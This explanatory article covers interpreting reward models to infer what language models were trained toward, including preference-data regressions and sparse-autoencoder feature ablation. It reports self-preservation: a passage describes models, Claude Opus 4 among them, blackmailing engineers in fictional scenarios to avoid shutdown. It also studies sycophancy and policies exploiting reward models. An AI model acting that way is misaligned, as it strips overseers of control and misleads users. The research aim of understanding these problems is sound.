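# Interpreting reward models to infer what language models were trained toward

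## Reward models, policies and what "trained toward" means

A reward model is a neural network that scores answers. Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude fit one to the choices of human raters, who read two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers then use its scores to train the language model that writes the answers. Researchers call this model the *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability.

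Training rewards the policy for whatever the reward model scores highly, so the reward model is evidence about what the policy was trained toward. That may be answers people like, answers that benefit them, or surface features such as length and a confident tone. These can be hard to distinguish by looking only at the policy's behavior. In most conversations, a model that has learned to please its users behaves much like one that helps them.

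### From text predictor to assistant

A language model starts out as a *base model*, trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, explains that a base model given "What is the capital of Italy?" may well continue with more quiz questions instead of answering, because quiz pages list one question after another.

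*Post-training* covers everything developers do next to turn the predictor into an assistant. OpenAI set the standard recipe with InstructGPT in 2022. Lambert (2025) describes its three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook named after the method (RLHF for short). Developers first train the base model on questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to reply. They then collect *preference pairs*, each made of two answers to one prompt and a label for the preferred one, and fit the reward model to them. In the last step, the policy repeatedly answers batches of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from the *base policy*, the model as it stood before this last step, which can already answer questions. In the ideal case,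 training ends with the base policy's probabilities reweighted by an exponential of the score.

In the last step, the policy learns from the reward model's estimate of what raters would have chosen, on answers that no rater has read.

### How choices become scores

Developers usually build the reward model from the same question-answering model they are about to train. They add a *reward head*, a single small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number.

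To connect these numbers to the raters' choices, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73% of raters will choose A.

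Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the rater's choice. When A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Each choice of B then narrows the gap about 2.7 times as strongly as a choice of A widens it, so the two effects cancel when 73 in 100 raters choose A. The gap between two scores therefore settles at the log-odds of the raters' choices.

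This means only differences between scores are meaningful. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%. The loss also only compares answers to the same prompt, so scores of 1.2 for a cooking answer and 0.5 for a legal answer don't show that the cooking answer is better.

The gap also reflects how many raters prefer an answer, not how much the choice matters to them. If 95 out of 100 raters slightly prefer a formatting habit, and only 60 out of 100 prefer a correct drug dosage because the other 40 cannot tell that the alternative is wrong, the formula puts the formatted answer ahead by 2.9 and the correct dosage ahead by 0.4. The policy's reward gain from the formatting is then about seven times as large. Developers have also tried to record strength of preference. According to Lambert, Meta's Llama 2 team added a margin to the loss for pairs that raters had scored far apart, and the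 Llama 3 team removed it after the gains shrank.

### Approval, benefit and artefact

The *target* of training is what training rewarded, whatever its designers intended. It could be approval, benefit or an artefact. *Approval* is the rater's or user's favourable judgement of an answer when they read it. *Benefit* is how far the answer serves the user's real interests, and researchers often measure it by a stand-in such as correctness. An *artefact* is a feature that raises the score but affects neither approval nor benefit.

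A user might write, "I've had a cold for three days and I think antibiotics will clear it up. How do I ask my doctor for some?" One answer agrees and drafts the request. Another explains that colds come from viruses, which antibiotics don't work on, and recommends rest instead. The scores we would expect for the two answers depend on the target.

| Target | Higher-scoring answer | What would reverse the order |
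|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whichever most raters prefer | A different panel of raters |
| Benefit | The correction | Only a change in the medical facts |
| Artefact (length, say) | The longer one | Padding the shorter answer |

If 60 raters in 100 prefer the agreeing answer, perhaps because it did what the user asked and sounds kind, a pure approval model scores it about 0.4 higher than the correction. If the raters were pharmacists, the correction would probably score higher. A model that scores benefit ranks the correction higher even when it is worded curtly.

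Whether length counts as an artefact depends on the raters. Some raters like long answers, and a reward model that has learned this is tracking their approval. Length is an artefact if raters would be indifferent between a long and a short answer of equal quality, but the reward model scores the long one higher because good answers in its training data happened to be long. These cases cannot be distinguished by examining the reward model alone.

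Most prompts don't help separate the targets. If a user asks for the capital of Italy, the correct answer pleases the rater and serves the user, and the fuller answer may well contain it too. Prompts that contain a false belief are more informative. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used them to test public reward models for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

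On the other 60 to 70%, the corrections did at least as well, so these reward models do not simply reward agreement. The result for the minority is harder to interpret, because raters may have liked agreement, or the instruction to agree may have changed the wording in some other way that the reward models score highly.

### Why a reward model is an approval predictor

The Bradley-Terry loss fits the reward model only to the raters' choices, with no term for truth or the user's later welfare. If the raters never knew that an answer was wrong, the error can affect its score only through something else they noticed.

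Shapira and colleagues make this precise for an idealised case with unlimited comparisons, a network flexible enough to represent any scoring rule, and raters whose choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The fitted scores then reproduce the raters' choice rates, so any bias toward agreement in the scores must come from the raters. They contrast this with training on unit tests or proof checkers, where a reward that favours wrong answers comes from a badly specified check.

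Whether a reward model leans toward agreement depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, so a finding that raters usually prefer agreement is not enough to predict which way the scores lean. Suppose raters compare each of ten agreeing answers with the same correction equally often. Nine of the answers each win 60% of the time. The tenth tells the user to finish a friend's leftover pills, and it wins 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all the comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the fitted reward model scores agreement slightly *lower* on average.

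Calling a reward model an "approval predictor" is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the raters approved of. When raters can recognise a correct answer and care about correctness, the answers they approve of are more likely to benefit the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest that approval and benefit can differ in two ways. A rater may favour the more supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same misconception as the user. Based on the second, they conjecture that reward models will favour agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They did not test this, but it seems plausible, and if it is true, the identity of the raters would be part of the evidence for interpreting a reward model.

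Real reward models also fall short of the ideal because they learn from a finite set of pairs, which many scoring rules can fit equally well. If the preferred answer in every pair was both correct and longer, "score correct answers higher" and "score longer answers higher" fit the data equally well. The two rules start to give different scores once the policy learns to pad its answers. Artefacts get into reward models mainly through this ambiguity. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in the related problem of inferring an expert's goals from behaviour, where several distinct rewards can explain the same behaviour.

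The formula can also fail, because it gives each answer a single strength and raters' real choices may not fit that pattern. Shapira and colleagues prove that a lean among the raters still carries over to the scores if it is large compared with the average misfit between the formula and the choices. Their proof does not cover smaller leans.

### From reward model to reward, and from reward to policy

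An investigator must make two inferences to get from a reward model to a claim about a language model, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

One inference is from the reward model to what training rewarded. It requires that the reward model supplied all or a large part of the training signal. It also depends on which answers the policy produced. A reward model might give its highest scores to some bizarre flattery, but if the policy never wrote any, training never rewarded it.

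The other runs from what training rewarded to what the policy learned. Training may have been too short or too narrow for a rewarded behaviour to take hold, and a policy can do things that no reward encouraged. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a case of the latter. In fictional scenarios, models from several developers had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic considered two explanations: its post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour came from the pretrained model and post-training had done too little to discourage it. It now thinks the second is largely responsible. Its alignment training at the time was mostly ordinary chat without tool use, whereas the model used tools in the blackmail scenarios. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller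 model, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off. The smaller model is indirect evidence about Opus 4, but the case is a reason not to assume that a policy's faults were rewarded in training.

### Reward models beside rubrics and checkers

Lambert's three steps cover less of post-training than they did in 2022. The book's web edition, the RLHF Book, now treats RLHF as one part of post-training, alongside fine-tuning on demonstrations and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution.

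*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) adds another signal, the rubric, for tasks without a checkable answer. As *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, a language model marks each one as met or not, and the training code combines the marks into one reward. For the antibiotics question, a rubric might add points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and subtract points for suggesting leftover pills. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that rubrics are increasingly the default for open-ended tasks, and warns that the reward inherits the grader's quirks and biases.

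Laboratories mix these signals in different proportions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update, lists correctness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things its reward signals have to cover. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. In *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai combines fixed rules, trained reward models that output a score, and language models acting as judges. Z.ai found the scoring models efficient and steady, but easier for the policy to exploit through superficial patterns. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional scalar reward models. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases where it can verify the answer, and elsewhere the policy itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics and a small set of human annotations.

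Preference data is still used in training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". Public descriptions can also be much vaguer. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* says that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, underwent "substantial post-training" toward the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should behave. For many current systems, then, a reward model accounts for only part of the training target, and outsiders may not know how large a part.

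### The order of work

An investigator can examine the evidence in the order training produces it. The preference data comes first, because it shows which features the pairs separated and which always occurred together. The reward model's internal features come next, and suggest what might be driving the score. The investigator can test those suggestions by scoring answers that differ in only one respect, then look at cases where approval and benefit conflict, like the two replies about antibiotics. The policy comes last, and comparing its behaviour before and after training is the only direct way to measure how much of the reward model's preferences it adopted.

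## Checking what the preference data could teach

A reward model can learn a distinction from preference data only if some of the paired answers differ on it. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the gap between two scores, so anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand questions like the one about antibiotics, and both answers in every pair agree with the user. Raters can still choose between them on tone or detail, but their choices don't show whether they would have preferred a correction. Training on these pairs therefore doesn't teach the reward model to favor either agreement or correction.

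The finished reward model will probably still score an agreeing answer and a correcting one differently. That difference would come from another source, such as the pretrained network the model was built on or a feature that tends to accompany agreement. An investigator who has checked the preference pairs will know not to attribute it to the raters' opinion of agreement.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how the source of the answers being compared affects what a model learns from preference data. They tried to train language models toward one of four broad values, including traditional and secular-rational ones. The prompts came from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics. GPT-4o acted as the rater, picking whichever answer came closer to the chosen value. The researchers varied only the source of the answers.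 With answers drawn independently from one model, or with PRISM's original answers from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat their originals about as often as chance would predict. When the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", win rates rose to around 70–90%.

The judge applied the same preference each time, so the difference came from the pairs. On a separate set of everyday prompts, only 15% of ordinary sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values, compared with 60% with the new instruction. The experiment trained policies rather than reward models, but a reward model trained on the same pairs would also have too few of these answers to learn from.

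### Measurable and expressed preferences

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a dataset's *measurable preferences* from its *expressed preferences*. Measurable preferences are the ways the paired answers consistently differ, and expressed preferences are the differences that predict which answer the rater chose. Finding measurable preferences requires only the answers, so a developer can look for them before paying anyone to label the pairs.

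PRISM and Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues later built, show why the distinction is useful. Both asked raters to start conversations about values. PRISM's paired answers differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. Community Alignment used the instruction for diverse answers, and its pairs differ more in content, such as luxury versus budget recommendations. None of the features that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment concerns refusing a request, so the dataset is a poor source for learning what raters think of refusals.

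### An early regression on chosen features

The earlier work on expressed preferences started from features that researchers had picked in advance. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, more authoritative or closer to the user's stated beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a pair, and turns the sum into a probability with the same S-shaped formula as Bradley-Terry. It correctly predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

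With the other features held equal, a single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also helped an answer win. When Sharma and colleagues refitted the regression on different subsets of the data and with individual features removed, belief-matching remained among the most predictive, though an authoritative tone predicted more in some runs. These raters seem to have rewarded both agreement and truth, so a reward model fitted to their choices would have learned to reward both to some degree.

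The finding does not explain sycophancy in general. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open checkpoints, from base models to released assistants. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models and present in every post-trained one. A second kind of sycophancy had a different origin. Post-training also includes fine-tuning on demonstrations, so even the first result does not show that preference data caused the behavior.

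### Finding the features automatically

A regression on chosen features can only detect the effects of features someone thought to include. Movva and colleagues instead extract the features from the preference pairs, in three steps.

They first convert each answer into a *text embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The result describes how the two answers differ, but a person can't read it. So they train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference from 32 features, with about four active per pair. This limit pushes the autoencoder toward differences that recur across many pairs. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does. Larger autoencoders mostly added near-duplicates and predicted choices no better.

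Next, a language model reads five pairs on which a feature is especially strong and writes a short description, such as "refuses user's request". To check the description, another model uses it to mark 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. Between 16 and 31 of the 32 features passed on each dataset.

Finally, they fit a logistic regression for each feature:

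P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γd))

Here z is the feature's value, d is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. Including d prevents a feature from getting credit merely for appearing in longer answers, provided the effect of length follows the formula. But each regression contains only one feature besides length, so two features that usually appear together can both get credit for the same choices. Sharma and colleagues instead put all 23 features into a single regression.

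### From a coefficient to a win rate

The coefficient β is hard to interpret because raising z by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that A wins by e^β. To get a more readable number, Movva and colleagues refit the regression with z replaced by 1 when A has more of the feature and 0 when B does. They then predict A's chance of winning in both cases, holding length fixed, and report the average difference as the change in win rate.

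The largest effect on LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, is −31 percentage points for refusing a request. The researchers had shuffled the order of the answers, so the case where only A refuses mirrors the case where only B does. If a refusing answer wins a share p of these comparisons, A wins p of the time in the first case and 1 − p in the second. The difference is 2p − 1, and setting it to −0.31 gives p ≈ 0.345. A refusing answer therefore beats a non-refusing one of the same length about 35 times in 100. The matching β is roughly −1.28, which lowers A's odds of winning from 1.9 when B refuses to 0.53 when A does.

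By the same arithmetic, a change of −14 points means about 43 wins in 100, and +12 means 56. Both effects are modest, but they are averages. On the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, voters almost always chose the answer that complied.

### How much of the signal the features hold

Movva and colleagues ran the method on seven datasets, and on five of them compared its predictions with those of a reward model fine-tuned on the same pairs. They scored both by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random pair in which response A was preferred above a random pair in which response B was preferred, so guessing scores 0.5. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

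The share of the improvement that the features recovered varied widely around the average. On LMArena they recovered 93%, so a short list of readable differences accounts for nearly everything the reward model could predict. On HH-RLHF they recovered only 30%, reaching 0.587 against the reward model's 0.789, so the list leaves out most of what a reward model learns from that dataset.

This seems inconsistent with the earlier regression, whose 23 features nearly matched a reward model on part of the same dataset. The two studies used different samples and measures, but a likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 read the whole conversation when it compared the answers, while the embeddings cover only the answers. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote. None of the 24 features that passed the check on HH-RLHF describes agreement with the user's beliefs, although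 Sharma and colleagues had found it to be one of the best predictors on that dataset. When Movva and colleagues gave a predictor information about how prompt and answer interact, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674. The absence of sycophancy from a list like this is therefore weak evidence that raters did not reward it.

### What raters chose, and where datasets conflict

Preferences for direct, on-topic answers and for headings and lists recur across the datasets. The preference for headings and lists also appears in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which found that raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured.

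Expressing uncertainty also counts against answers in several datasets. In HH-RLHF, answers that express uncertainty or deflect lose 14 points. Answers with the closest feature in PRISM lose 10 points, and answers with cautious, noncommittal framing lose 21 on LMArena.

LMArena voters punish refusals, while in HH-RLHF an answer that goes along with a violent or illegal request loses 14 points. To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues chose 12 general features and had a language model mark them on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes help an answer on LMArena and on Reddit, where upvotes serve as the labels, but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly prefer an informal tone, while the clearest preference in PRISM is for a formal one. Emphasising harms and negative consequences helps on Reddit and hurts in Community Alignment.

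Some of these reversals may reflect the setting as much as the raters, since a joke that suits a Reddit thread may be useless to someone asking an assistant for help. Either way, they matter for interpretation because developers often train one reward model on a mixture of datasets, and the standard loss has no way to represent two groups that disagree. If the mixture gives the groups similar weight, their preferences can cancel, and the reward model's scores may seem unaffected by something that each group cared about. Someone who infers the training target from only one of the datasets can even get the direction of a preference wrong.

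*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent check. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark which answer in each pair showed more of each trait on a fixed list. Each trait's score is the agreement between these marks and the raters' choices beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs on which the trait differed. On 10,000 LMArena conversations, the traits associated with winning included structure (0.17), length (0.16), factual correctness (0.11) and confidence (0.10). Admitting uncertainty and refusing both scored −0.05.

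That figure looks much smaller than −31 points because it is on a different scale. Their measure of agreement beyond chance is the same 2p − 1 as above, before the multiplication. Refusal separated the answers in 16% of the pairs that Movva and colleagues examined, and −0.31 × 0.16 is about −0.05, so the two studies agree closely on refusal. They do not agree closely on formatting, where the same calculation gives 0.09 against 0.17, probably in part because Findeis and colleagues did not hold length constant.

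### Sorting the features by target

A preference in the table counts as evidence of benefit if the losing answer would be worse for almost any user. It counts as approval if raters disagree about it or reward something with no clear link to the user's interests. It is undecidable if the answer depends on facts that the dataset does not record. Raters approved of the winning answer in every row, so "benefit" means only that approval and benefit favor the same answer.

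| Difference between the answers | Dataset | Change in win rate | Reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative answer, not a refusal or brief acknowledgement | PRISM | +44 | Benefit | The other answer gives the user almost nothing |
| Prose instead of lists | Community Alignment | −48 | Approval | About 18% of raters prefer prose |
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 | Approval | In the strongest cases the request was toxic |
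| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | HH-RLHF | −14 | Undecidable | Depends on whether the confident answer was right |
| Optimistic, omits critique | Community Alignment | +12 | Undecidable | Depends on whether the critique was relevant |

The evidence that preference data record raters' approval is strongest for formatting. The Community Alignment dataset records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate effect for each rater. The preference between prose and lists varied far more across raters than any other. A different panel could reverse it, as we would expect if the data record taste. The MultiPref dataset, where experts and non-experts labelled the same pairs, shows a smaller difference. Findeis and colleagues found that the preference for length had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts. Both groups liked longer answers,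 so changing the panel would alter how much a reward model favoured length, but probably not whether it did.

The HH-RLHF result on uncertainty is easy to over-interpret because the feature groups together two kinds of hedging. Raters were right to prefer directness when the model could have answered correctly, but they rewarded confident guessing when it couldn't. A reward model may learn to penalize any admission of doubt.

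The optimism result may mean that raters wanted the question answered, not that they liked flattery. The feature's full description refers to omitting "social and systemic critique", not criticism of the user. In the same dataset, answers that give practical suggestions instead of turning the question into an ethical or systemic one gain 36 points.

Something similar seems to explain why answers that emphasise sustainability lose 34 points there. In one example, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommends renting or thrift shopping for environmental reasons. Three quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the topic is an unlikely explanation. Rejecting an off-topic answer probably served the user. But Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is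 relevant, in which case the penalty would be an artefact.

A small effect can be informative too. On LMArena, when a model falsely claims it can generate images instead of admitting it can't, its answer's win rate falls by only 3 points. If voters had closely tracked how much answers helped, a false promise should have lowered the win rate much more.

### Changing the labels to test the reading

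None of these regressions shows that a reward model learns the preference they describe. Movva and colleagues tested this for refusals on LMArena. They fine-tuned a small reward model on the data and evaluated it on RewardBench 2, a public test set for reward models. On the safety questions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy, the model scored 8.9%. A score that far below guessing means the model had learned to prefer unsafe answers.

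Then they swapped the labels on the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusing answer became the preferred one. A reward model trained on the data with 1,000 swapped pairs reached 46.2% on safety. Its accuracy on the other parts of the test, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the labels on a particular kind of pair and the reward model changed with them. It also complicates the idea that a reward model predicts approval, since the edited labels record what the researchers thought voters should have preferred. A developer could make the same kind of edit privately, so a public dataset may not match the version a reward model learned from.

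### What the regressions leave open

The features correlate with raters' choices, but they may not be what the raters responded to. A rater who picks the answer with more headings may have liked its clearer argument. This distinction often doesn't matter for predicting the reward model, which can learn from either, but it determines whether a preference for headings counts as approval or as an artefact.

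The raters' choices are also less reliable than a regression makes them look. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the typical rater in PRISM and in a second dataset, PluriHarms, is routinely inconsistent across similar prompts. Averaging over many raters removes some of this noise, but not a bias that they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that raters who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, so checking whether they agree with one another won't find the problem.

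The most serious gap concerns benefit. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because correctness could dominate the choices there and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. This makes sense for studying taste, but those questions offer some of the clearest evidence on whether raters preferred what was true or what sounded good. The other two studies partly fill this gap. Both found that truthful or factually correct answers tend to win, but both relied on a language model to decide which answer was more correct. If the model and the rater both mistook a wrong answer for a correct one, the rater's choice would have counted as a preference for truth.

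## Reading the features inside a reward model

When two features nearly always appear together in the preferred answers, investigators can't tell from the preference data which one the reward model learned to rely on. The trained model provides better evidence. If its developers publish the weights, investigators can run the model on an answer, record its internal activations and work out which ones raised the score.

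### The score as a sum

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called its internal state, for each token it reads. At first the list represents only the token itself. Each layer in turn then adds two more lists to it, one from an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward block, which processes what the state already holds. Many open reward models start from Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers and a state of 4,096 numbers for each token.

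The reward head reads the state at the last token of the answer. It has one weight for each number in the state, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the state, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant that cancels when we compare two answers. The weights w also give a direction in the space of possible states. Moving the state along w raises the score, and moving it the opposite way lowers it. Moving it at right angles to w doesn't change the score.

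A reward model is simpler to analyse than a chatbot because it outputs a single score, whereas a chatbot's last layer gives a separate number to each of tens of thousands of possible next tokens. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that builds every tool on w, the direction the reward head uses to compute the score from the final state. The final state is the sum of the starting state and everything the blocks added, so the score is also a sum, with one contribution from the starting state and one from each block (64 in a 32-layer model). The split is exact if we treat the rescaling step just before the head as part of the head.

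Each contribution comes from a whole block, though, and a block does many things. If the last feed-forward block added 5 points, we can't tell whether they were for agreement or for length.

### From blocks to features

Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues applied to text embeddings, offer a finer split. Here, researchers train one on the reward model's own internal states, and it learns to rebuild each state from a few active features:

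h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each feature has a fixed direction d, its activity f says how strongly it is present in this answer, and c is a constant. Putting this into the formula for the score gives

r ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + constant

The number w · d is the feature's *alignment* with the reward head. It is the same for every answer, so an investigator can calculate it without running the model. A feature with an activation of 3.0 and an alignment of 0.4 adds 1.2 to the score.

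In the example of the user who wants antibiotics for a cold, suppose the agreeing reply activates an agreement feature at 3.0, which adds 1.2, and a vagueness feature at 0.5 with an alignment of −0.8, which subtracts 0.4. Its total is 0.8. The correction activates only a medical-fact feature, at 2.0 with an alignment of 0.3, for a total of 0.6. The agreeing reply leads by 0.2, so the model predicts that about 55% of raters would choose it. If we ablate the agreement feature by setting its activity to zero, the correction leads by 1.0, and the model predicts that about 73% of raters would choose it.

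In practice, the autoencoder rebuilds the state imperfectly, and the part it misses can also raise or lower the score. The formula holds only for features of the state that the head reads. Later layers may amplify a feature from a middle layer, cancel it or combine it with something else before it reaches the head.

### Ablating features in a 7-billion-parameter model

Two researchers tried this on an open reward model with about 7 billion parameters, which its developers had built on GPT-J, an early open language model, and trained on HH-RLHF. The researchers trained six sparse autoencoders, each with 32,000 features, one on each of six layers between the 2nd and the 20th. These layers don't feed the head directly, so they couldn't rely on alignments and had to measure each feature's effect by removing it and running the rest of the network.

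Removing 32,000 features one at a time would have been very slow, so the researchers first estimated the effects with a method called attribution patching, which calculates how fast the score changes as a feature's activity changes. If the score rises by 0.4 per unit and the feature is active at 3.0, removing it should lower the score by about 1.2. One calculation covers every feature, but the estimate is wrong if the slope changes as the activity falls to zero, so the researchers averaged the slope over four points in that range. They then removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects one at a time, which took about a hundredth of the computation needed to do this for all of them.

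They ran this on the 2,000 of roughly 155,000 pairs where the model scored the preferred and rejected answers furthest apart, so they could have missed features that matter only in closer comparisons. For each remaining feature, they read the examples where removing it changed the score most, guessed what it responded to, and wrote new answers to test the guess.

One feature responded to "I don't know". Ablating it raised the score of one preferred answer from 4.79 to 6.02 but didn't change the score of the rejected answer, where the feature wasn't active. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the feature had cut the predicted odds that a rater would choose the preferred answer by a factor of 3.4. When the researchers wrote a prompt to which "I don't know" was the intended reply, the reward model scored that reply below both an irrelevant fact about Paris and a joke.

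| Pattern in the answer | Effect on the score | Features ablated | Score gap after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | 1 | Smaller; punctuation explained some of the rest |
| Repeated text | Lowers it | 2, then a few more | Nearly closed in one example, but not across a larger set |
| Web addresses | Lowers it | Top 5 | Still open |
| "Thank you. No problem!" added to a correct answer | Raises it | 4 | Closed for only a few of the wordings |
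| "You're right" or "I stand corrected" | Raises it | 3 | Smaller, but still open |

The features had the expected effect in every row, which is good evidence that the model uses them. But some of the gap nearly always remained, so the patterns also affected the score in ways that the ablated features didn't capture. For repetition, the researchers averaged over five questions and several wordings. Ablation had its largest effect on exact repeats, a small one on paraphrases, and none on answers without repetition. This supports their interpretation of the feature, because ablating a broader feature would probably have changed the scores of the other answers too.

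Movva, Sharma and their colleagues found that raters in the same dataset tended to reject hedged answers and prefer ones that matched the user's beliefs. The model therefore plausibly learned its penalty on "I don't know" and its reward for "you're right" from its raters' approval. A penalty on repetition serves nearly any reader. The penalty on web addresses is harder to explain. Raters may have disliked invented links, but the model marked down the characters that make up any address, including a useful one.

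### Would reading the answers have found as much?

One commenter on this work doubted that the autoencoders were necessary. Developers already read high-scoring answers, notice that many are long or contain "thank you", edit an answer to match, and check whether its score rises even though the answer is no better. This takes little effort and has exposed strong biases, such as the one toward length.

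The researchers replied that features make the edits more reliable. Someone who shortens an answer to test the effect of length may also delete the final full stop, and punctuation affected this model's scores. Comparing the active features before and after the edit would reveal the unintended change. This is a reasonable point, but they had not compared their method with the simpler one.

Newer work gives the commenter some support. *UNMASK* (2026) found the familiar patterns of length, formatting and refusal in the RewardBench 2 test set by analyzing only the text, without looking inside any reward model. On the safety questions, an answer's odds of being preferred were 161 times higher if it contained an apologetic refusal. However, these patterns are in the test data, so they show only what a reward model could have learned. An investigator would still need the model itself to find out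 whether it learned them.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how a text baseline can correct a feature's label. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's internal states for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, hoping to find features of good reasoning. A selected set of features separated the two groups cleanly, but a simple classifier that used only the words and phrases in the text also separated them well, with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. Much of the difference was whether the solution was finished: 99% of the high-reward solutions contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others. Without the baseline, features that tracked the presence of a final answer could easily have been labeled as features of good reasoning.

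Another commenter was concerned about the handwritten test answers. An assistant would rarely reply "Thank you. No problem!" to a factual question, and the researchers believed that no assistant turn in the training data did so. The high score may only show that the reward model behaves oddly on text unlike its training data. Unless a policy under strong optimization pressure found this weakness, the feature is weak evidence of what training rewarded.

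A third asked whether the features were crude because of the reward model or because of the method, since a sparse autoencoder can only express fairly simple features and may miss subtler computations that compensate for them. The researchers suspected the reward model, which was small and trained on inconsistent data, but the unexplained gaps are compatible with either explanation.

### Building the features into the reward model

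One way to avoid unexplained gaps is to make the autoencoder part of the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this with SARM, described in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They keep only the first half of a Llama 3 model's layers and attach a trained autoencoder's encoder, which turns the model's internal states into feature activities. The 8-billion-parameter version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The reward head gives each feature a weight, and the score is exactly the sum of each feature's activity times its weight.

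The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, while the best conventional reward model built on a Llama of the same size scored 71.8, so the readable design did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. The trained features therefore help, although a model whose features have no particular meaning still came within about five points.

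Researchers can also edit the weights. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safe answers by a constant. This raised the scores of preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed scores elsewhere. The small change elsewhere follows partly from the design, since changing a feature's weight can't affect the score of an answer in which that feature is inactive.

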